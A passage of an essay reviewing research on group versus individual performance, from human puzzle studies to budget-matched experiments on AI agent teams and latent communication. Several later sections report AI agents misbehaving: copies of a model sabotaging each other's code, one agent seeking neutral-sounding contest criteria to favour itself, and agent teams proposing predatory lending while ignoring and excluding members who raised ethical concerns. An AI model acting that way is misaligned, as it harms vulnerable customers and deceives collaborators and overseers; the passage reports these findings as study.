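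If A + B gives the two-letter answer DG, for example, D must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. A player could then ask for D + DD + DDD, continuing up to nine D's in a row, if the rules allow a sum that long. The answer is 123456789, which reveals nine letters at once and leaves only 0 for the tenth. Few people would think of this sum, but anyone who knows arithmetic can see why it works once someone suggests it.

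In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin and colleagues found that groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and proposed more complex sums. This is a harder test than beating an average person, because the best individual is chosen from several separate attempts. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), Wiley and Jensen also found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals on number puzzles.

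Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three in Laughlin's experiment. Because good answers were easy to recognise, a fourth person would help only if they often saw something the other three had missed. The groups also had no fixed division of labour, so the results don't rule out larger gains on jobs that people can divide.

*The wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Stafford) also describes an experiment in which some groups learned to break a numerical question into smaller ones. To estimate how many piano tuners work in a city, for instance, a group might estimate the number of pianos and how many one tuner can service in a year. These groups made better estimates than groups whose members only shared their first guesses. The effect was small to medium, at 0.26 standard deviations. People who used the same method alone did not get this benefit, perhaps because in a group, other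 members can correct a bad estimate of one part before it affects the total.

A good chess move is harder to recognise than a correct sum. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The team chose each move by plurality vote, so a move could be chosen without a majority. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game.

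The team lost to an existing individual, but it made Kasparov work so hard that it must have played far better than most of its members could have alone. This was one game with one way of organising a crowd. Voting is poorly suited to chess because a plan often takes many moves, and voters can choose the first move of one plan and the next move of another as different people take part or change their minds. Members with perfect communication would know the reasons behind each move as well as its vote count, but one of them would still have to find moves as good as Kasparov's.

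### Whether some groups are generally smarter

Groups beat individuals at some tasks and lose to them at others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use this pattern to define general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in groups, where those that do well at one task tend to do well at others.

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* describes a study in which 192 groups of three to five people did a range of tasks. One statistical factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. The equivalent factor for individuals usually accounts for 30% to 50%, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*. A group's score on this factor also predicted how well it would do on a new task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer checkers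 and 0.28 for architectural design.

The members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with the group factor, at 0.15. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions and took equal turns in conversation. Groups with more women also did better, which Woolley and colleagues attributed to women's higher scores for reading emotions. They have since replicated these findings several times, including in a large 2021 analysis led by Christoph Riedl.

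The evidence is weaker when other researchers' studies are included. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the group factor and performance on separate tasks, which means the factor accounted for about 7% of the differences in performance between groups. Most of the studies also hadn't measured members' intelligence properly, so they couldn't show that the factor was more than a side effect of having clever members. Individual intelligence appeared to predict even less, with a correlation of 0.06, but *High-performing teams* points out that this figure comes from only five samples. Rowe and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that group intelligence matters more than individual intelligence.

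Another review, by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Performance on planning, creative work and tasks with conflicting interests depended on several separate abilities. The finding about reading emotions is also open to question, because the usual test makes it hard to tell healthy adults apart. It asks people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, and many healthy adults score near the maximum.

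Even if the group factor is real, it only compares groups with one another. A group could score higher than every other group and still do worse than its best member working alone. The findings are more useful as advice on how to run a group. If one person does most of the talking, for example, the others have fewer chances to mention facts that only they know.

Louis Rosenberg has proposed a technical solution to that problem, conversational swarm intelligence. A large group splits into many small chat rooms, and an AI agent in each room passes the room's main points to other rooms. Hundreds of people can then take part in a discussion without each having to read everything. Rosenberg has reported large gains on intelligence-test puzzles, but he runs a company that sells the technology. Beating the average participant is also a much easier test than beating the best one.

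### When faster sharing leads to worse answers

Rosenberg's system spreads ideas quickly through a large group. Some theorists argue that this can be harmful, because people may stop looking for new ideas once they hear a fairly good one.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled researchers trying to find out which of two methods works better. Each researcher uses the method they currently think is better, and updates their beliefs from their own results and those of their contacts. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to end up with the better method.

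A simplified example shows why. Suppose an old medicine is known to cure 50% of patients and a new one actually cures 55%. Five doctors each give the new one to 20 patients. If they share all their results, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover. All five doctors would then switch back to the old medicine and never learn that the new one is better. If they keep their results to themselves, each has about a 25% chance of seeing fewer than 10 patients recover and switching back, but the chance that all five do so is about one in a thousand. At least one doctor will almost certainly continue testing the better medicine. The others benefit only if they eventually hear the results, so never sharing isn't ideal either.

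David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar effect in a simulation of agents looking for good solutions to a complex problem. Each agent copied a contact who was doing better, or tried a small change to its own solution if no contact was. When everyone could see everyone else, the group improved quickly and then got stuck. When agents could see only their neighbours, the group did better in the long run. Much the same happened with the AI coding agents that all settled on one program when they had full visibility.

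People don't always behave like these agents. *Mandevillian intelligence* describes an experiment in which people searched for the highest point on an invisible curve. When the curve had one peak, groups found it sooner if information spread quickly among them, because members could tell from each other's good results which way was up. When there were several peaks, a group that agreed quickly could end up on one that wasn't the highest.

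Winter Mason and Duncan Watts then tested groups of 16 people on a complicated landscape that should have favoured slow communication, but groups in networks that spread information quickly did better. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports the opposite result from an experiment in a data science competition. Groups with slower networks won in every trial. They found better solutions, and their members' solutions were also better on average.

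*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* suggests that these results may conflict because the effect of faster communication depends on how people copy each other. In its simulations, slow networks did better when agents copied whoever had the best solution, and fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. A single lucky result can attract every agent that copies the best performer, but it has little effect on agents that wait until a solution becomes popular.

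When members start copying each other also matters. *Copy or collaborate?* simulated groups that worked for ten rounds. Groups that began by copying conformed too early. When members collaborated for at least one round before copying, a fully connected group had better best and average solutions than a group whose members formed a chain. The fully connected group could use its connections to explore more ideas at first and to spread the best one later.

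Extra connections never have to make a group worse, because members can ignore what they hear. The pairs of unequal ability in Bahrami's experiment, for example, could have matched their better member by always using that person's answer. When freer communication does make a group worse, it is because of how members respond to it, and an ideal group would respond differently.

An ideal group of doctors would share every result and still ask one of them to keep testing the medicine that currently looked worse. A real doctor might refuse, because their patients would probably get worse treatment while the information mainly helped other doctors' patients. People competing to find solutions face a similar choice. Copying the leader is the safest way to improve their own score, while trying something new is risky and benefits everyone who can copy it later. Members with identical goals would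 take that risk whenever the information's benefit to the group outweighed the harm to the person collecting it.

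## Experiments comparing AI teams with a single AI

Researchers can come much closer to the equal-resources comparison with AI teams than psychologists can with groups of people. They can give every agent the same goal, count the tokens it uses, and give the team and a single agent the same total token budget. People in groups compete, get bored and protect their reputations, and nobody can measure how much thinking each of them does.

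In nearly all these experiments, the single agent uses the same model as the team, so a win doesn't show that the team could beat the best AI or person in existence.

### Why the budgets have to match

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that many of the gains credited to teamwork come from the extra tokens teams use. They gave single agents and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require chaining several facts together. Across three families of models, the single agents matched or outperformed the teams.

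Tran and Kiela base their explanation on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. Suppose one agent reads a 50-page contract and sends another a one-page summary. The second agent can't learn more about the contract than the summary contains, while a single agent that had read the contract could go back to any clause. This explanation depends on the assumption that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Real models overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive as this problem gets worse.

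A customer may care more about getting the best result than about equal budgets. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that teams do better by finding useful ways to spend more tokens, and that the extra cost is worth it for valuable work such as coding.

A single agent can replace some teams. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) started with a team that solved maths word problems, in which one agent broke each problem into steps, a second solved it and a third checked the answer. Li then had a single agent do all three jobs in labelled parts of one reply. Across this test and two others, on coding and on questions that combine several facts, the single agent was between 2 percentage points less accurate and 4 points more accurate than the team, and used 54% fewer tokens on average. The coding result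 is weak evidence because Li checked only whether the code was valid, not whether it worked.

According to Li, this replacement works when all the agents use the same model, share their whole history and can take turns without losing anything. It fails for teams whose members have private information, argue opposite sides or produce independent answers.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

The largest set of budget-matched comparisons is Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, which now covers 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and a way of organising agents. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five designs:

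- A single agent does the whole task.
- In an independent team, agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task, hands out the parts and checks what the other agents send back.
- In a decentralised team, every agent can message every other, and they debate for several rounds to reach a consensus.
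- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also send each other some messages directly.

Every design had the same tools and instructions. Agents in teams got fewer steps each, so that the totals would match.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
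| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best at finding information on websites (+9.2%) and at office tasks (+5.6%). On average across all the benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The independent teams never voted, so their poor results aren't evidence against voting.

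In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's filings, and a third its operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings. A single agent tended to study each of these less thoroughly. The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall.

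Google Research also scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and Minecraft planning 0.42, so this score can't explain why teams did so well at the first and so badly at the second. The order of the steps is a better explanation, and it fits the theory of critical paths. But the researchers came to it by reading the agents' records after seeing the results.

### When one agent is already good enough

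Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already did well. Google Research puts the turning point at a success rate of about 45%, above which the losses from coordination tend to outweigh the gains from extra agents. This rule held for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line benchmark. But decentralised teams outperformed single agents on office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

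The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than the headline suggests. The effect that held up best in Google Research's checks was that teams, as expected, also do better on tasks that a single agent does well. The evidence that adding agents helps less when one agent already does well was no longer clearly significant after corrections for testing many effects at once and for having only six benchmarks.

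Another widely quoted result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that errors caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not of how often teams failed. By Google Research's other measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

A coordinator seems to catch some mistakes before they reach the final answer. Single agents lost track of facts they had already established at a rate of 16–25%, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Adding direct messages between members, as in the hybrid design, raised the rate of misread messages, clashing assignments and similar failures from 1.8% to 12.4%.

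Google Research then fitted a formula that predicts success rates from the model's capability, the task and several measures of coordination. On combinations that the researchers had held back, it had an R² of 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates. A simpler formula, based only on the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added almost nothing to these predictions. The full formula was more useful for choosing between the five designs, picking the best one for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 54% for a formula based on the model's capability alone.

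The budgets were also very small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. A single agent took about seven turns of roughly 670 tokens each, while a hybrid team took 44 turns of about 110. The fitted curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which leaves about 30 tokens per turn, too few to coordinate anything complicated. The same messages would use very little of a budget of millions of tokens, so these results may overstate the overhead of coordination on large jobs.

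The matching of computation may also have been imperfect. Single agents and centralised teams had nearly equal average success rates, but Google Research reports about three times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents. These figures imply that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams used more computation and still did not outperform single agents on average.

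### How many agents thirty agents are worth

A team can also waste its budget if every member produces the same answer. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents to see how many contributed anything different. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard in a group than alone.

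The earlier formula for effective team size used a fixed correlation r between members. Bertalanič and Fortuna let it change with the size of the team by setting r = c × n^(−β), which gives

effective team size = n / (1 + c(n − 1)n^(−β))

The parameter c measures how similar the agents are, and β measures how quickly that similarity fades as the team grows. If β is 0, the similarity never fades, and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team. A team therefore benefits from a low c and a high β.

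Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly measured a team's effective size by the variety of its answers. A team split evenly between two answers has an effective size of 2, however many members it has. The agents first answered alone and then revised twice. In the debate condition, agents saw the other agents' answers before each revision. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. In a placebo condition, agents saw answers to unrelated questions.

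On two multiple-choice tests, β was close to 0 in every condition. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, thirty debating agents produced hardly more variety than one. On arithmetic problems with open-ended answers, self-correcting agents had a c of 0.34 and a β of 0.25, which gave thirty of them an effective size of about six. Debate raised c to 0.57 and lowered β to 0.01, reducing the effective size to 1.8.

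The only change that raised the ceiling for debating teams was to mix three families of models:

| Test | c with one model | Ceiling | c with three models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

Mixing lowered c but left β near 0, so even the mixed teams had a ceiling. Rearranging the discussion made little difference. Agents that saw four other agents' answers in each of three rounds ended up agreeing about as much as agents that saw two others' answers in each of six rounds.

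Developers can fit the formula to teams of five or fewer agents and predict the effective size of teams of up to 30, with average errors of 5–12%. But low variety isn't always bad, since thirty agents that all give the right answer also have an effective size of 1. This may partly explain why a larger version of the same model had a c of 0.96 on the exam questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether agents tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, the teams had a fixed ceiling on the arithmetic problems too, even without debate.

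Mixing models doesn't guarantee better answers either. In a small test on finding information on websites, Google Research found that centralised teams of mixed models averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. Mixed decentralised teams gained 2 points, which Google Research mostly attributes to the stronger model in each team.

### Adding copies of one model

Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed only the number of copies. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to eight agents, each with its own invented personality, beliefs and expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, reading the whole conversation each time, and then the first agent wrote the final answer.

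Teams of small models got worse with more agents. Larger models often improved at first and then declined, and the best team size depended on the subject. In abstract algebra, for example, Qwen2.5-72B got 61% of answers right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. For these figures, Li and colleagues padded the conversations with filler so that every team read the same amount of text, so the decline can't be due to length alone, though filler is easier to ignore than another agent's mistaken argument.

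The records suggest that extra members can add confusion to a discussion. When a team of four or five discussed a question about Aristotle's view of people who knowingly do wrong, the agents apologised to one another, exchanged praise and began to confuse two of Aristotle's terms. With eight agents, so many repeated the correct answer that the confusion no longer mattered.

The exact curves are not very reliable because each subject had only 17 questions. The teams answered each question three times, so the rise from 61% to 73% represents six more correct answers out of 51. In another setup, algebra accuracy fell from 75% to 50% when a sixth agent joined, a drop so sudden that it may be partly noise.

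These comparisons didn't give teams and single agents equal token budgets, and larger teams used far more tokens. Two agents post six messages in three rounds, and if each agent reads all the earlier messages before it posts, they read 15 in total. Eight agents post 24 messages and read 276. Despite using less computation, a single agent reasoning step by step did at least as well as the best of these teams in abstract algebra and on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

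### Debate or a simple vote

Agents that disagree can argue or vote. Debate lets an agent with a good argument correct the others, but it also makes their errors more alike, which weakens any vote they take afterwards. Bertalanič and Fortuna observed both effects. On the arithmetic problems, debating agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, but their variety fell sharply.

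Debate raised accuracy on those problems by 16 percentage points, from about 10%. Self-correction, in which agents don't see other agents' answers, raised it by 18 points. On all three tests, the accuracy of the two methods differed by less than 5 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the benefit comes from a second look at the question, and that other agents' arguments contribute little. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

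They compared debate with a plain vote mainly by how varied the answers were, so their results don't show which is more accurate. Google Research cites work by Andries Smit and colleagues, who found in 2023 that debate wasn't reliably more accurate than taking the most common of one model's repeated answers. The results depended heavily on the task and the debate's setup.

Some studies report that debate wins, but against a weaker opponent than voting. In results that Li and colleagues reproduce from an earlier paper, debate solved 17% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition with one model, compared with 10% for a single agent using the same model. With another model, debate solved 20% and the single agent 17%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these are differences of two problems and one problem. The single agents also answered only once, whereas a fair comparison would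 have had them answer many times and vote. There is no good evidence yet that debate generally beats voting on the same budget.

### More effective but less ethical

Most of these tests have one right answer, but companies want agents for open-ended work, where a team and a single agent may make different choices as well as different mistakes. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an AI consultancy and an AI software team and gave them 12 tasks in which profit or efficiency conflicted with ethics. They based the ten consultancy tasks on cases US federal agencies had brought against companies.

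In one task, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and it proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of copies of the same model proposed finding customers in poor areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

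Other AI models graded the consultancy proposals, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude as the ethical standard. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap on a seven-point scale fell from 2.9 points to 2.3, so refusals explain only about a fifth of it.

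The division of labour was part of the cause. An agent that only searched the web or projected revenue rarely considered whether the whole plan was acceptable, and it tended to overlook ethical limits that weren't written into its part of the task. Some agents did raise concerns by email, but the other agents ignored the emails and later left the senders off the mailing list. The messages arrived intact, so a better communication channel alone wouldn't have helped.

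The study is weaker evidence that teams are more capable. It didn't give teams and single agents equal budgets, and an agent that refuses to exploit borrowers will score badly on profit however clever it is. When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the team's ethical disadvantage in consultancy shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, and its business advantage shrank from 0.55 to 0.06. This suggests that the business advantage of teams using the older model came mostly from their greater willingness to make harmful proposals. On a news recommendation task, however, the gap between teams and single agents stayed the same with the newer model. The OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap.

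### One agent each or one for everyone

Unlike the consultancy's agents, which all worked for one client, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each worked for a different user while sharing a scarce resource. The paper compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while teams achieved 30% when their agents could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

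The coordinator also did better in the other three environments. In one, agents for four programmers had to merge software fixes before a deadline. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator 92%. In a fully booked clinic where information about urgent patients arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams handled 70% of cases successfully and the coordinator 85%. In a test with group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

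The teams lost despite using more computation. Running 74 of the 77 scenarios once with messaging teams of Opus 5 takes about 3.4 billion tokens, compared with about 2 billion for all the other arrangements combined. If the question is whether a group can beat an individual with equal resources, this is a clear loss for the group, because one agent with everyone's requests did better with fewer tokens.

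Team theory assumes that all members want the same thing. Copies of one model don't always meet this condition, because each copy takes its goal largely from its instructions, and copies serving different users can have conflicting goals. Paliskara and colleagues kept the same model and messaging system but added a leader to the teams and told it to rank jobs by their value to the whole group. With this change, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator.

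Different goals were only part of the problem, because the coordinator also had all the information in one place. In the test with meals and trips, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had read it in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% of reruns without it.

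In the clinic, agents often failed to act on information they had received. When facts came in over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to help the patient, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases. The agents often booked a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. The teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95% when agents were told to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and finish booking before ending the call. The coordinator's success rate was 84%, but apparently without the extra instructions, so comparing it with the teams' 95% isn't fair.

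### Limits of these tests

Most of the teams were small. Google Research's teams had at most nine agents and those in the same-model study had at most eight, though the clinic had up to 52. The experiments therefore couldn't have shown benefits that appear only with hundreds of specialists or several layers of management. Most of the tasks were also short, whereas Anthropic has let swarms of agents spend 12 hours building a game together.

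The agents communicated in text, which uses tokens both to write and to read. Google Research notes that the overhead might be quite different for models able to share their internal states directly.

The experimenters also used general-purpose models without training them to cooperate in these teams. Epoch AI expects future agents to have such training. In the clinic experiment, a few instructions removed most of the teams' failures, which suggests that training could help a great deal. But training could also make a single agent better at using a large budget, so it wouldn't necessarily favour teams.

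Newer models have overtaken most of those in these experiments. The strongest models Google Research tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Progress could change the results in either direction. Other agents can add less to the work of a stronger agent, and copies of that agent may agree with each other more. But stronger models can also work better in teams, as the larger models did in the same-model study. Claude Opus 5 is newer than any of these models, but its teams still did worse than one coordinator in all four of Paliskara and colleagues' environments until the researchers changed the teams' instructions or organisation.

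## Experiments on communication between AI agents

A single coordinator with every user's request did better than teams whose members had to tell each other what they knew, partly because the members served different users. To measure how much performance is lost through communication alone, researchers need agents with a common goal and a question that is easy for anyone who has all the facts.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. It was based on hidden profiles, tasks that psychologists use with people, in which the shared facts favour the wrong option.

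Groups using the model Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups using the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. If four agents each tossed a coin, the right option would get at least three of the four votes 31% of the time, so those other groups did about as well as chance or worse. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

That single agent used the same model as the group and had the same facts that the four agents held between them. Its score shows how well the group could have done with perfect communication, so the group's shortfall measures the loss from imperfect sharing. The shortfall was about 15 percentage points for Mythos 5 and 64 to 83 points for the other models. The groups did worse even though four agents in a discussion almost certainly use more computation than one agent working alone.

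An agent in this test has to notice that its private fact matters and mention it, and the others have to give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. The published results give only the final votes, so they don't show which step failed most often. A few sentences are enough to describe a leaking roof, so a faster channel probably wouldn't have helped much.

Anthropic interprets the results as showing that groups improve as models get more intelligent. But only one model did well, and *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) points out that nobody knows why. Azhar and Warren had earlier found a similar loss when they blended several models' answers. The blend kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

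### Deciding whom to believe

Anthropic also tested whether agents can be too trusting. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which route to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned about the lying, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. Mythos 5 chose well about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

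The hidden-profile test rewards a group for listening to one member whose facts contradict the consensus, while the lying-scout test rewards an agent for ignoring its scout. Telling agents to trust each other more would probably improve their results on the first test and worsen them on the second. Mythos 5 did well on both, so greater trust in other agents can't alone explain its results.

### A forum for 45 agents

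Another of Anthropic's experiments compared 45 agents that shared a forum with agents that worked separately. Both groups searched open-source software for security flaws. The agents with a forum all received the same instructions and could look anywhere in 15 projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. The separate agents each had to search a particular part of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the results were:

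| | 45 agents with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws that the other group missed | 254 | 9 |

Most of the forum agents' apparent threefold advantage in efficiency came from being free to choose where to look. About half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories, the only place the separate agents were allowed to search. Within those directories, the two methods were about equally efficient at finding flaws. The forum may have helped the agents choose well, since they built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw. To test this, Anthropic would need to give separate agents the same freedom without a forum.

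The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both was worthwhile. The model also mattered a great deal, since a group using Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws with the same forum.

### Building one program together

The agents looking for flaws could work independently, because a flaw missed by one agent didn't invalidate what another found. Anthropic then gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game whose parts had to fit together. The agents used a forum and a shared code repository.

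Agents proposed changes to the game through pull requests, which others could accept into the main program. With 80 agents, groups using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because the agents avoided collaboration by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

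Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace that didn't suit human players. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which better communication wouldn't have fixed.

The agents in the previous experiment agreed on what they were trying to build. In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing the others' instructions. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Talking didn't remove the conflict of interest, even when the agents agreed on a way to settle it. In several Mythos 5 runs, they agreed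 to hold a contest and keep the fastest version, but in one of them the agent using Rust looked for neutral-sounding criteria that would favour Rust.

### Copies that make the same choice

Communication is also less useful when all the agents have the same ideas. When 30 copies started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a group to build impressive things, and over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

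Thinking alike helps when agents all need to do the same thing. Agents acting as rival sellers kept their prices equal to the penny without private messages, just by watching a public list. Thinking alike does harm when agents need to do different things. In one run of an experiment where agents shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

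Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. But such agents would find it harder to understand each other, and might not be able to use the fastest channels.

### Sending internal states instead of words

All of these agents communicated in text, and Anthropic notes that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. Latent communication tries to reduce this work by sending some of the numbers inside a model instead of text. It is still a research technique, and according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed teams of agents communicate only in natural language.

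A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. When the model produces a new token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and combines their values. It stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. An agent that sends only text doesn't share this cache, so the receiver has to build its own from the words alone. If the sender passes on its cache, the receiver can continue as though it had read the same text itself.

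*Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys 18 methods, including some that send either the numerical form in which tokens enter a model or the model's states between layers. Methods commonly send caches because the receiver can use them without further processing.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which the agents also think without words. An agent normally turns its final internal state into a token and reads that token back in. In LatentMAS, it feeds the state itself back in, after a small adjustment, and does this up to 80 times. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text.

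Zou and colleagues compared this with a single agent and with a similar team that used text. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in turn. These are some of the results for the model Qwen3-14B:

| Test | One agent | Team using text | Team using caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 83.7% in 536 s | 93.8% in 3,729 s | 95.2% in 1,952 s |
| Medical exam questions | 64.7% in 1,360 s | 80.3% in 4,142 s | 80.7% in 1,420 s |
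| Programming | 76.8% in 1,084 s | 81.1% in 4,062 s | 86.5% in 1,285 s |

On average over nine tests, teams that communicated through caches were about four times as fast as teams that used text and wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens, but they were only 2.8% to 4.6% more accurate. Their accuracy advantage over a single agent was larger, but this doesn't show that a team beats an individual with the same resources, because the single agent took less time and answered only once.

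Zou and colleagues also calculate that text would need about 471 tokens to express what one internal state of Qwen3-14B can hold. This estimate depends on an assumption about how models represent ideas, and the extra capacity makes no difference when an agent has little to communicate.

### Communication between different models

LatentMAS works without extra training because all its agents are copies of one model. The same numbers mean different things in different models, so one model can't directly use another's cache. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) solves this by training a small neural network, the fuser, to translate between two models. Both models read the same question. The fuser converts the first model's cache into the second model's format and adds it to the second model's own cache. It also learns which layers benefit from the addition and changes only those layers.

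Fusing the caches of two very small models with Cache-to-Cache raised the second model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 35.5% to 42.9%. When the first model wrote an explanation in text instead, the second scored 41.0%. Writing the explanation took about 1.3 seconds, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. Across a range of tests and choices of first model, Cache-to-Cache was about 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than text.

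Fu and colleagues also trained a fuser for two copies of the same model. Averaged over four tests, a single model scored 41.5% after ordinary training on the same data, the two copies scored 46.4%, and the two different models scored 48.0%. About three-quarters of the improvement over the single model therefore didn't require a different model.

Each pair of models needs its own translator, and each translator works in only one direction, so a group of ten different models might need 90. Copies of one model don't need translators, but they also have the most similar ideas.

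### Whether the receiver uses the message

An agent that receives a cache might do better because of the information in the cache, or because receiving any cache changes how the agent works. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, distinguished these explanations by secretly giving the receiver a cache from a different question.

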